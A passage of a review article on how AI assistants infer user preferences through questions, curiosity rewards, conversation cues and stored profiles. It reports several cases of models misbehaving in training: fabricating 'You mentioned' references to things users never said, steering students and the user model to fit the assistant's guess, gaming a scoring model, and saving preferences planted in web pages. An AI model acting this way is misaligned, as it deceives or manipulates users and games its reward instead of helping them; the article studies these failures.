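Either answer to the question about evidence leaves odds of 80 to 20, which have an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. If 60% of specialists and 40% of laypeople would say yes to a question about bullet points, either answer leaves odds of 60 to 40, which have an entropy of 0.971 bits. The gain is then only 0.029 bits, about a tenth as much.

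Later questions tend to provide less information. After a "yes" to the question about evidence, another question that separates the types equally well provides 0.182 bits, because the first answer has already made one type more likely. The information gained also depends on the starting odds. If nine in ten users are laypeople, the question about evidence provides 0.105 bits, and a user who answers "yes" is still more likely to be a layperson (69%) than a specialist.

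Bose and colleagues tried this version, but a plainer one did better and produced their main results. It has no types. For each criterion, a linear regression predicts the user's preference from the answers so far:

preference = β₁ × answer₁ + β₂ × answer₂ + ... + noise,

with the β's learned from the complete profiles. Bayes' rule still supplies the uncertainty around each prediction, and the information gain of a question is how much it should shrink the uncertainty about the others. The whole belief model has about 12,000 parameters, while the language models that CAPE competed against had 8 billion.

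### What five questions add

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four of the *PrefDisco* tasks, with five questions per user and a language model again playing a user who volunteers nothing. They mainly compared CAPE with a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which received a single score at the end of each practice conversation. Learning from that score is hard because it doesn't show which of the five questions helped. With 20 criteria to ask about, there are more than 1.8 million possible sequences of five questions. CAPE avoids the problem by learning from each preference in a profile separately.

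The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. A generic answer scores 0, and an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100.

| Method | Questions asked | Medicine | Competition maths | Social reasoning | Common sense | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
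| Population average | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

CAPE scored 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for a model trained with reinforcement learning. The trained model had mostly learned a fixed sequence of questions, and on competition mathematics it asked every user the same ones regardless of their answers. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE asked them different next questions 39% to 62% of the time, depending on the task.

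But the population average already reaches 75.5% without any questions, so asking a new user five adds only about five points. A company that doesn't know what its users generally want on each criterion would gain far more from finding that out than from designing a clever interview.

An assistant that asks questions should still fall back on the population average for whatever it hasn't asked. The low score (25.3%) of the model that was simply told to ask supports this. That model reported only preferences found in the user's answers, and the model that wrote the response had instructions to use neutral defaults for everything else. The score therefore reflects what a handful of answers can achieve without any knowledge of other people.

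An average gain of five points could come from large gains for a few people. Answers written for the average user work badly for the therapist, so asking a question could help the therapist much more than a typical patient. Bose and colleagues report averages over users, so their results don't show how the benefit was distributed.

The choice of question mattered very little. Picking questions at random from the belief model's 15 criteria scored within 0.01 of the best strategy on a five-point scale, which is no more than the variation between repeated runs. On three of the four tasks, the researchers didn't use information gain in their main results, because asking about the most uncertain preference had done slightly better in validation. Most of the benefit came from correlations between preferences, which let the assistant infer the ones it didn't ask about. When Bose and colleagues removed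 these correlations from the belief model, its results stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked.

CAPE saves the new user effort, but only because other people have already supplied complete profiles. In the tests, language models wrote the profiles of 50 users for each problem. A company would have to persuade real people to state their preferences on every criterion, and since people seem reluctant to describe themselves even briefly, it would probably have to pay them. It would also have to check what the belief model had learned because, as Bose and colleagues warn, correlations in a population can carry social biases.

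Another worry is that both studies used only simulated users. A language model that invents a formal, meticulous person may give them all the preferences that go with the stereotype, and real people probably fit stereotypes less closely. If so, five answers from a real person would reveal less about their other preferences than the tests suggest. Simulated users can also be too agreeable. In a variant of the reinforcement-learning system where users elaborated on their answers, the assistant learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned" and then refer to things the user had never said. The simulated user accepted these false references, though a real user would presumably have objected.

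### Facts that make advice safer

The case for asking new users questions is strongest when they want help with their health, their money or a personal crisis, because not knowing a key fact about them can do more damage there than misjudging the style they prefer. Misjudging style usually makes an answer too long or too technical. Alignment scores mostly concern style, so a gain of five points from asking five questions may understate the benefit.

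Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, give the example of two people who ask whether it is selfish to sometimes want everything to stop. One is a 27-year-old venting about stress at work, and the other is a 19-year-old who is considering suicide. An assistant can't tell them apart from the wording of the request, and a sympathetic reply that it isn't selfish could comfort the first but endanger the second.

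To measure how much such facts matter, Wu and colleagues built 14,000 scenarios from Reddit posts and synthetic text, covering seven areas, including health, finance and relationships. Each scenario paired a question with ten facts about the person asking, including their age, job, finances, emotional state, mental health and any history of self-harm. Six language models answered every question both with and without these facts. The evaluator always knew the facts, and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's situation. The average rating rose from 2.8 without the facts to 4.0 with them, and every model improved.

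Most assistants will not have all ten facts, so Wu and colleagues also built a system, RAISE, that asks for them one at a time. In advance, it searches for the order of questions that raises the safety rating most for each kind of request. During the conversation, it follows the order for the most similar request and checks after each answer whether it has enough information to respond. In this test, Wu and colleagues report an average rating of 2.86 with no facts. Letting the model wait to respond until it had enough information raised the rating to 3.56, and planning the order of the questions raised it to 3.77, close to the 4.0 that models achieved with all ten facts. RAISE asked only 2.7 questions per user on average.

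As with CAPE, choosing the questions well added less than the rest of the method, but the gain was not negligible. The facts that mattered most overall were the user's emotional state, mental health and self-harm. Wu and colleagues compared this fixed set of three with the best of the 120 possible sets for each scenario, and concluded that no fixed set was good enough. An assistant may need to ask someone considering a loan different questions than it asks someone considering leaving a partner.

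The ratings somewhat exaggerate the gain in safety, because two of their three parts are empathy and fit. An answer that takes a person's circumstances into account will score higher on fit even if the generic answer would have done no harm. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) looked at safety alone and found a smaller benefit. The study collected advice on health and finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model rate its safety from 1 to 7. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with low income, chronic illness and little support, the advice scored 5 when the rating model was given no information about the user and 3 when it was given the user's profile.

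Kempermann and colleagues then added one, three or five facts from the profile to the user's request. For the most vulnerable users, this raised the score from 3 to almost 4. For users with low vulnerability, the score changed little because the generic advice was already safe for them. Scores did not differ significantly between adding the facts that professionals considered most relevant and adding those that ordinary users said they were most likely to mention. The two lists were largely the same. For health questions, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts.

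A few facts make advice safer for the people most at risk, but they don't make it safe. Kempermann's profiles contained 14 facts, and the five in the request may have left out something important. The models may also have failed to use the facts they were given. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers did not check their judge against human experts. Wu and colleagues may have found a larger effect partly because of which facts they supplied, since a history of self-harm changes what counts as a safe answer far more than a person's level of education does.

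Those facts are also the hardest to ask for. The people in Wu's scenarios never had to decide whether to tell an assistant that they had harmed themselves. Some real users would refuse, and others would lie or leave. Even without a profile, an assistant can respond with care to anyone who asks a worrying question, by asking how they are and mentioning where to find help.

### When to stop asking

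The information gain of a question can't settle whether to ask it. It measures how much the assistant would learn, but not whether the answer would improve the response, or whether the improvement would justify the interruption. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose a rule that does take these into account. Let V be the expected usefulness of the best response that the assistant could give with its current beliefs about the user. The value of a question is how much it would raise V on average:

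value of question = sum over answers of P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now).

The assistant picks the question whose value most exceeds the time and effort the user needs to answer it. If no question is worth that time and effort, the assistant stops asking and responds.

In the earlier back pain example, with nine patients and one therapist, suppose a plain answer is worth 10 points to a patient and 2 to the therapist, while a clinical answer is worth nothing to a patient and 10 to the therapist. If the assistant doesn't ask anything, its best choice is the plain answer, which is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 points on average. If it asks about medical training and gets an honest reply, it can give everyone the right answer, worth 10. Asking therefore adds 0.8 points on average, so it is worthwhile if the interruption takes away less than that from each user.

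Suppose the assistant instead asks whether the user wants to see the evidence, with the same 80% and 20% as before. This gains 0.105 bits of information but is worth nothing, because the assistant should give the plain answer whichever way the user replies. Even after a "yes", the user is probably a patient, and the plain answer averages 7.5 points, against 3.1 for the clinical one.

Higher stakes have the opposite effect. Suppose 2% of users have a condition that makes the usual painkiller dangerous. Recommending it scores −200 points for these users and 10 for everyone else, while a safer, weaker treatment scores 5 for anybody. If the assistant doesn't ask about the condition, its best option is to recommend the painkiller, for an average of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8. If it asks first, it can recommend the safer treatment to users with the condition, and the average is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02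 × 5 = 9.9. The question is worth 4.1 points, five times as much as the one about medical training, although it yields less than a third of the information (0.14 bits against 0.47).

Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, varying the penalty for asking a question. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each task and the rule needed no tuning. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared a similar method with information gain on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods based on reducing uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but had to ask 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

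Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried their method on household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who wants non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Including examples of other users' preferences in the prompt helped here too, as the method satisfied only about 50% without them.

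Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' calculation also allows for users correcting an answer after they have seen it. If having to reply "more detail, please" takes 2 points off the therapist's score, giving everyone the plain answer first scores 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 9.8. Asking everyone about their training takes half a point off each user's score, which leaves 9.5. Answering first and adjusting is therefore often better for matters of style. This doesn't work for the painkiller, because a patient who doesn't know that it is dangerous for them has no reason to object, and may already have taken it.

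These calculations depend on numbers that nobody knows precisely. In both studies, the users were simulated and the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question. Paid workers put up with a long run of simple questions, but an unpaid user may resent the second one. The probabilities come from a language model's guesses about the user, and an assistant that is overconfident in those guesses will underestimate the value of asking and ask too few questions. The methods also look only one question ahead. In the back-pain example, the answers to two questions that are each worthless alone could together make it more likely than not that the user is a therapist, and so change the assistant's response.

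A designer can apply the rule without exact numbers. The assistant should ask a question only if it can identify a plausible reply that would change its answer. The question is then worth asking when the improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting that reply, outweighs the user's trouble in answering. The assistant should usually guess when users would notice a wrong guess and could easily correct it. It should ask first, even if the risk is small, when a wrong guess could do harm that users wouldn't notice in time.

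## Inferring preferences during a conversation

An assistant that guesses first and adjusts later has to learn from what the user does next. If it gives the therapist a plain answer about back pain, the therapist might reply, "Which trials is that based on?" A patient who gets the clinical answer might reply, "What's a nerve root?" Neither has stated a preference, but each reply is strong evidence of which kind of user is asking.

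Some user behaviour is better evidence of preferences than others. A correction such as "shorter, please" clearly applies to the current answer, but the user may or may not want short answers in general. A follow-up question shows what the last answer left out or failed to explain. Silence is the weakest evidence, because a user who leaves after one answer may have got what they needed or may have given up.

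Word choice looks informative but can mislead, as Li, Zhang and colleagues found in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025). They studied an assistant that answers questions about a business software product. In 1,198 earlier queries, experts had used nearly twice as much jargon as intermediate users and had written longer sentences. The researchers then had 13 users take timed tests with the assistant's help, and the pattern reversed. Novices' queries were nearly twice as long as experts' and contained more jargon (1.97 terms against 1.22), because the novices often copied the wording of the test questions. An assistant that inferred expertise from wording could have taken them for experts and given them terse, technical answers. (The one in the study didn't do this, because the researchers had set each person's level in advance.)

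### A reward for learning about the user

When Bose and colleagues trained a model with a single score at the end of each conversation, it mostly learned to ask a fixed list of questions. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by adding a reward after every reply, based on how much the assistant has just learned about the user.

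Their training uses four language models. One is the assistant, the only one being trained. Another plays the user, and a third scores the whole conversation at the end. The fourth, the user model, reads the conversation after each reply and gives a probability for each type of user. These probabilities make up the belief, b. Ideally, each reply would update the belief by Bayes' rule, as each answer did in the version of CAPE with user types. In practice, the user model outputs the probabilities directly, so their accuracy depends on how well it interprets the conversation.

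The simplest curiosity reward is the rise in the probability of the user's true type:

bonus = b(true type) after the reply − b(true type) before it.

If the user in the earlier example is equally likely to be a specialist or a layperson, the assistant starts with a belief of 0.5 in each type. It then asks whether the user wants to see the evidence for each treatment. When a specialist says yes, the belief that they are a specialist rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the assistant earns 0.3. However, one layperson in five also says yes. In that case, the belief that they are a layperson falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the assistant loses 0.3.

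Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding a fall in entropy, the measure of uncertainty used to choose questions in CAPE. Computing this reward doesn't require knowing the user's true type, but the assistant receives it for becoming more certain even when its belief is wrong. In the example, the assistant receives the same reward, 0.278 bits, whether a specialist or a layperson says yes.

Another version of the reward uses the logarithm of the true type's probability. The assistant earns log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits when the answer points to the right type and loses log₂(0.5/0.2) = 1.32 bits when it points to the wrong one. The average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits, the same as for the entropy reward. The two rewards are therefore equal on average if users answer honestly and the user model updates correctly on their answers. They differ if the assistant finds another way to make the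 user model certain.

### When the bonus leaves the goal unchanged

The purpose of the conversation is to help users, and a bonus for classifying them could distract from that. Wan and colleagues draw on an established result about potential-based reward shaping, which describes bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged. (A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation.) The reward for each turn becomes

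new reward = task reward + γ × Φ(b after the reply) − Φ(b before it).

Here the potential, Φ, is a function of the belief, such as the probability it assigns to the true type. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each turn it is delayed.

Suppose γ is 1 and the belief in the true type goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.94. The assistant gets bonuses of 0.3 and 0.14. The theorem also requires the potential to be zero once the conversation has ended, so the last step subtracts 0.94. The three terms add up to −0.5, which depends only on the starting belief. Every other conversation with this user would give the same total, so the bonuses can't make a worse policy score higher than a better one. They only move some of the reward earlier, to the turns in which the assistant learned something. If the developer leaves out the last step, the assistant keeps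 the 0.44, and training rewards it for knowing the user at the end even if that didn't help.

The theorem also requires the bonus to have exactly this form, with the same γ as the task reward. A bonus for how high the belief is on each turn, rather than how much it has risen, doesn't qualify. An assistant that identified the user on the first turn would collect that bonus on every later turn, so it could gain by dragging out the conversation.

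Even when its conditions hold, the theorem covers only the best possible policy, which a real training run may never find. It also preserves the best policy under the task reward, so it doesn't correct a faulty task reward. Wan and colleagues' set-up assumes that a user's type stays the same throughout the conversation. In the software study, however, the right answer length depended on how much of a hurry people were in. During the timed test, they found the tailored assistant slightly more frustrating than the ordinary one, but when four novices compared answers again without a time limit, they picked the longer, tailored ones as more helpful 79% of the time.

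### The exercise and teaching experiments

In the first experiment, the assistant acted as a health adviser. It talked with a simulated user and then recommended an exercise strategy, earning the task reward only if the strategy was correct for the user's profile. After learning from example conversations, the assistant chose correctly 54% of the time. Reinforcement learning with only the task reward raised this to 68.5%, and adding a curiosity reward raised it to as much as 87.5%. Wan and colleagues suspect that the assistant trained without the curiosity reward memorised links between superficial details and strategies, which didn't carry over to new users, while the one trained with it learned to ask questions that helped it tell users apart.

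This task suits the method unusually well because the right answer follows from the user's profile. The second experiment was closer to ordinary use. A teacher model explained a topic to a simulated student who preferred a particular way of learning, such as stories or hands-on work. Both knowing the student and explaining things well help a teacher in this setting. Gemini compared pairs of conversations and judged which was more personalised and which was better overall.

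All the rewards based on the true type made the teaching significantly more personalised. Most also made the conversations worse overall, although the potential-based ones did less damage. The exception was the reward for a rise in the logarithm of the true type's probability, which produced significantly better conversations than training without a bonus. This may be because a logarithm penalises confident mistakes severely. If the belief in the true type falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the assistant loses 0.49 under the simple bonus, not much more than the 0.3 it loses for the milder mistake above. Under the logarithmic bonus it loses 5.6 bits, over four times its loss for the milder mistake.

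The assistant trained with entropy rewards learned to steer conversations. It did very well with one type of student and badly with the other, and it kept using hands-on teaching even when a student had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues think it was steering the user model towards classifying every student as the same type, because it was rewarded for making the user model more certain. The theorem offers little protection against this, because entropy is also a function of the belief, and a reward for reducing it can meet all the theorem's conditions.

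Training can go wrong even without a curiosity reward. When the final score ignored which student the teacher was talking to, the assistant trained without any bonus settled on a style called "role-playing video", which no student preferred but the scoring model rated highly.

Rewards based on the user's true type largely avoid the steering, but they require knowing that type. Wan and colleagues knew it because they had created the users. A company training on real conversations would have to ask people for their preferences or estimate them. The entropy reward doesn't need these labels, but it led to the steering.

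### Preferences that users leave unstated

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models infer preferences without this kind of training. Each simulated user had one to three hidden preferences and a question about travel, shopping, money, pets or medical care. The assistant could ask the user one question per turn for up to ten turns. After each turn it wrote an answer, and the conversation ended in success once GPT-4o judged that the answer met every preference. In another task, the assistant had to summarise a text for a user with hidden preferences about the summary.

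In the paper, success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, topic and number of preferences. With three preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% on shopping. The most common errors were identifying a preference but later ignoring or contradicting it, or applying it only partly. The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024. Current models are probably better at keeping track of what users have told them.

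Tsaknakis and colleagues also tested a version of the summary task in which the user saw a draft on every turn and could either answer the assistant's question or comment on the draft. In the standard version, the user only answered questions. With drafts, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 80% to 100% on news articles, from 71% to 98% on Wikipedia articles and from 64% to 100% on patents. Claude 3.5 Haiku also improved on all three. This supports answering first and adjusting afterwards, at least when users can judge a draft. But the simulated users had a list of their own preferences to check each draft against, and Tsaknakis and colleagues doubt that real people would stay so engaged or know their preferences so well.

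Often the evidence is in an earlier conversation, and the user never meant it as an instruction. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, built a test called RealPref around such cases. It has 100 synthetic users with 13 preferences each, 1,300 in total. Ten of each user's preferences appear in their past conversations, in four versions that run from explicit to implicit:

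- The user states the preference directly.
- The user mentions it while talking about something else.
- The user implies it through a metaphor, a rhetorical question or an emotional remark.
- The user reveals it over several conversations, for example by planning to try something and later describing how it went.

The other three preferences never appear, but a model could infer them from the reasons behind the first ten. Someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics to protect the environment may well want eco-friendly cleaning products too.

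Guo and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the answers. Scores fell as the preferences became more implicit, most of all for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which followed preferences best to begin with. The other models' scores had less room to fall because those models were poor at using preferences in open-ended answers even when the user had stated them outright.

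Scores also fell as the researchers added unrelated conversation, lengthening the history from about 2,000 tokens to 142,000. (A token is a word or part of a word.) At 142,000 tokens, answers were worse when most of the unrelated material came after the user revealed the preference than when it was spread throughout, so the distance from the preference matters as well as the length of the history. The three unspoken preferences were harder still. A one-line reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped every model with these. With the reminder, the weaker models scored higher on them than they had without it on the preferences that did appear. The models could evidently make some of these inferences but didn't without the reminder. Dey and colleagues found much the same when models had to decide whether to check a doubtful preference.

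The test format affects how well the models score. They did well on multiple-choice questions, partly because they could pick the option that stood out from the other three. When they had to judge whether a single option was suitable, many scored closer to chance.

### Running profiles and changing users

Rereading a long history for every request is expensive, and RealPref suggests that it also works poorly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, present a system called PersonalAgent that keeps a running profile instead. After each message it computes

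new profile = f(old profile, latest message),

where f is a language model trained to update the profile. Before answering, the system checks whether the profile covers what the request depends on, and asks the user if it doesn't.

Over ten turns with simulated users, PersonalAgent's preference alignment rose from 23.1% to 83.5%, with most of the gain in the first five turns. Without its training, the same small model went from 19.9% to 36.8%. When conversations lacked the information needed for the final request, PersonalAgent was 68.4% accurate, compared with 34.7% for the untrained model and 54.2% for the best alternative. Unrelated conversation lowered its accuracy by only 6% on one test, compared with 13% for retrieval-based methods. However, a mistaken entry becomes an input to the next update, and the system no longer has the original message to check it against.

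PersonalAgent and the curiosity reward both focus on finding out about the user. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the user as someone who changes during the conversation, partly because of what the assistant says. In the paper's example, a patient writes that they have been taking a new medication for two weeks. The patient could be anxious about side effects, pleased with their progress or thinking of stopping, and each calls for a different reply.

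Their system, PUMA, estimates the user's current state and predicts how each possible reply would change it. It then picks the reply with the lowest value of

G = expected uncertainty about the user's next state + expected mismatch between the user's next message and the outcome the system prefers.

The first term rewards learning about the user, much as a curiosity reward does, and the second rewards moving them towards a goal. Luo and colleagues tested PUMA on simulated clients in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. With one of the two language models they tried, 75.9% of clients became ready to prepare for change, compared with 52% for the best rival system. The figure fell to 55.2% without the predictions and planning, so most of PUMA's lead came from choosing replies for their expected effect on the client.

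### Simulated and real users

Language models played the users in all these experiments except the software study. Simulated users tend to have fixed preferences, answer truthfully and drop hints that a researcher planted. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used 550 real conversations from 50 people and had human annotators judge each step of personalisation.

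The first step was to extract lasting facts about the user, such as "is a Java developer". Annotators judged an additional 22% of the facts to be doubtful or wrong when they came from real conversations rather than synthetic ones. Just over half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that somebody is learning French. Another 16% came from confusing the task with the person, such as attributing five years of marketing experience to a user who had asked for a fictional cover letter. Such mistakes are less likely with synthetic users, whose conversations are designed to reveal who they are.

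The next step was to decide which facts should affect the answer to a new request. Human annotators marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked 40% to 60%. The models agreed with one another more than the humans did, so a vote among several models wouldn't correct this difference.

Finally, the models wrote one generic answer and one that used the facts humans had judged relevant. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. On average, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained slightly from personalising, while Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 did worse. Language models acting as judges gave higher ratings than the annotators, and several scored answers higher for explicitly mentioning a fact about the user, whether or not it improved the content. Explicit mentions barely changed the human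 ratings.

These results don't show that most users would be indifferent to personalisation. The annotators were judging answers for someone else, and they often disagreed. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.325, so the best model judge's correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings may be close to the highest achievable on this task. The annotators' disagreement is a weaker explanation for the inflated scores. Some of the "users" may also have been more than one person, because conversations were grouped by IP address, which several people can share.

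The main effects found with simulated users probably hold in the same direction for real users. Hints should be harder to use than plain statements, whoever gives them, and an assistant that gets feedback after each turn should learn faster than one that gets it only at the end. The sizes of the effects are much less certain. A rise in alignment from 23.1% to 83.5% over ten turns depends on a user who keeps revealing preferences and a model that scores the answers. No one appears to have trained an assistant with a curiosity reward and then measured whether real people prefer it.

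### When a guess shapes the evidence

Users can correct a wrong guess on the next turn of the conversation, which is an advantage over a wrong entry in a stored profile. The experiments with drafts and with PersonalAgent show that simulated users can correct an assistant within a few turns. But a real user has to notice the mistake first. If the assistant takes a patient for a therapist, the patient may read its difficult answer and conclude that back pain is complicated. The studies do not measure how often users miss such mistakes. The closest evidence is the survey in which most ChatGPT users didn't know about its memory, and people are presumably even less aware of guesses that no settings page lists.

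A wrong guess can also produce evidence in its own favour. Suppose 80% of specialists and 10% of laypeople would use the word "radiculopathy" unprompted. If the assistant thought a user was equally likely to be either, seeing them use the word should raise its belief that they are a specialist to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89%. Now suppose the assistant had used the word in its last answer, and that 60% of laypeople would then repeat it, while the figure for specialists stays at 80%. The belief should rise only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%. An assistant that ignores its own influence will be 89% confident instead of 57%, so its next answer will be more technical and give the user more terms to repeat.

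This loop is an argument rather than a finding, although studies have observed parts of it separately. The novices in the software study borrowed expert wording, but they took it from the test, not the assistant. Tsaknakis and colleagues give an example of early questions limiting what an assistant can learn. A simulated user who avoids spicy food asks for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asks about cuisine, then the kind of restaurant, and learns that the user avoids spicy food with its third question. Qwen2.5-7B also starts with cuisine, but then asks about regions of India, particular dishes and festivals, and doesn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. A less patient user might have stopped answering before then and been recommended spicy restaurants.

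An assistant can also miss evidence of a user's preferences because it never varies its answers. If it decides early on that someone likes short answers, it will stop writing long ones, and the user won't have a chance to say they prefer them. Offering an occasional alternative would help, though some of those answers would suit the user less well.

Steering has been observed, at least with simulated students, whereas this loop has not. The assistant that insisted on hands-on teaching was pushing users to match its guess about their preferences instead of revising the guess. PUMA goes further because it is designed to move the user towards an outcome, which is reasonable in counselling if the client wants to change. The formula would work just as well with "buys the product" as the preferred outcome, which raises a concern about how companies might use such a system, though Luo and colleagues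 did not test this.

The concern that curiosity rewards encourage prying also rests on argument alone. These rewards depend on how much the assistant learns, not on the user's discomfort, so an intrusive question scores as well as an equally informative harmless one. A correctly shaped bonus shouldn't make prying worthwhile in the long run, because its total is the same however much the assistant finds out. But the final score may not penalise prying either, and in the exercise task nearly anything the adviser learned could help it choose a recommendation. Wan and colleagues measured whether the recommendation was right, not whether a real person would have minded the questions. Developers could check for prying by having people rate the questions separately from the advice.

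Assistants could reduce several of these risks by stating their guesses. A single sentence, such as "I'm assuming you treat patients, so tell me if you don't", gives the user something to correct. Zhang, Liu and August's annotators gave almost the same ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user as to answers that didn't, which suggests that users wouldn't much mind. But the annotators were reading about strangers, and people may react more strongly to a guess about themselves, especially a wrong one.

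## Wrong, outdated and irrelevant profile entries

A wrong guess about a user can affect answers for months if the product saves it, and the user may never see the entry. Even a true entry can spoil an answer that it has nothing to do with. A profile could go wrong in five ways before someone asks about back pain:

- An entry is false. It says that the therapist has no medical training.
- An entry used to be true. It says that the patient is training for a marathon, which they ran three years ago.
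- An entry turns a one-off request into a lasting preference. It says that the therapist wants two-line answers, because they once asked for a two-line summary.
- An entry describes someone else. It says that the therapist has sciatica, because they once asked about a client who does.
- An entry is true but irrelevant. It says that the patient has two cats.

The cats are not a mistake in the profile. They become noise only when the product adds them to a request about backs.

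### How errors get into a profile

A memory system extracts facts from conversations, updates them when something changes and retrieves some of them for each new request. Most tests score only the final answer, so they can't show which step failed. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested extraction and updating separately in *HaluMem*. They used language models to write long conversation histories for 20 invented users, marked nearly 15,000 facts that a memory system should store, and ran the histories through memory systems that developers can add to their own assistants.

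The researchers could inspect the entries of five systems, which had extraction accuracies of 32% to 62% on the shorter of two sets of histories. Entries that matched one of the marked facts were 86% to 92% accurate, so most of the errors were in the additional entries. Some entries reversed what the user had said. When one user described a new fascination with parrots that had made them rethink an old dislike, the saved entry was "Dislikes parrots". In some conversations, the assistant mentioned a false detail that the user did not correct, and the systems saved between 19% and 55% of these details as facts about the user. The researchers planted these details, so they are probably rarer in ordinary use.

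Rewording what a user said also causes errors. *MemFail*, a 2026 test of memory systems, counts it as a mistake to save a liking for "sushi" as "Asian food". *MemGuard* (2026) gives "User is mildly sensitive to shellfish" as an example of a detail saved incorrectly. Both entries are hard to catch because they look reasonable. The first will lead to a few poor restaurant suggestions, but the second could be dangerous if the user has a severe allergy.

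Instructions for a single task are easy to mistake for preferences. For *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected preferences from real conversations. They left out chats dominated by rewriting, translating or summarising, because the requirements in them are usually temporary. They also left out role-play, where the character is easily confused with the user. An ordinary memory system has to handle all of these chats. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had five recent models write memory notes after a user asked for a two-line summary of a news article. GLM-5.3 Flash noted a preference for brevity in 45% of these sessions. In another test, a user who was organising a garage or planning a menu mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in 78% to 100% of sessions, and GPT-6 Luna turned it into a standing instruction to be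 gentle and reassuring.

Facts about other people also end up in users' profiles. Zhang, Liu and August found that one model mistook the experience in a fictional cover letter for the user's own. Similarly, a parent who asks about a child's asthma could be recorded as having asthma. Entries can also come from web pages that users ask a model to summarise, and two of the five models Cahyono tested always saved a "preference" planted in such a page.

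The model tends to treat profile entries as evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports a small test in which researchers deliberately altered stored values. The wrong values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. When the model had to diagnose the fault without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases.

### Facts that stop being true

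An accurate entry can become wrong without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the answer the next time the user asks about their commute. A search for stored text similar to "commute" will still find the entry about cycling and may miss the one about the broken leg. *TransMem* (2026) makes the related point that the assistant often needs the record of the change itself more than any single fact.

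Chao and colleagues built 400 such cases and hid each pair of messages in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation. They tested each case with three kinds of prompt. One was a direct question about whether the old fact still held. Another was a loaded question that assumed it did, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as one for this week's commute plan, that mentioned neither the bicycle nor the leg. The table gives the percentage of answers that took account of the change.

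| System | Direct question | Loaded question | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81 | 22 | 63 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59 | 4 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 2 | 23 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37 | 1 | 16 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90 | 77 | 38 | 68 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but it rarely challenged one that the user's question assumed was true. This matters because people often make assumptions when they talk to an assistant.

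LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems in this test, still left most outdated facts in place. When new evidence arrived, it found the old entry in 60.5% of cases but judged that only 3.3% of those entries needed an update. The profile then held both facts, with nothing to show which was current. Chao and colleagues' CUPMEM decides whether to keep, replace or retire old entries as soon as a new fact arrives. It also checks entries on related subjects, since a house move can make a stored commute obsolete.

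These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's rebuilt memory now revises entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This is fairly easy when the event has a date. It is harder with a broken leg, which has no fixed end date. The entry about cycling may become true again once the leg heals, so deleting it would have been a mistake too.

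### An accurate memory in the wrong place

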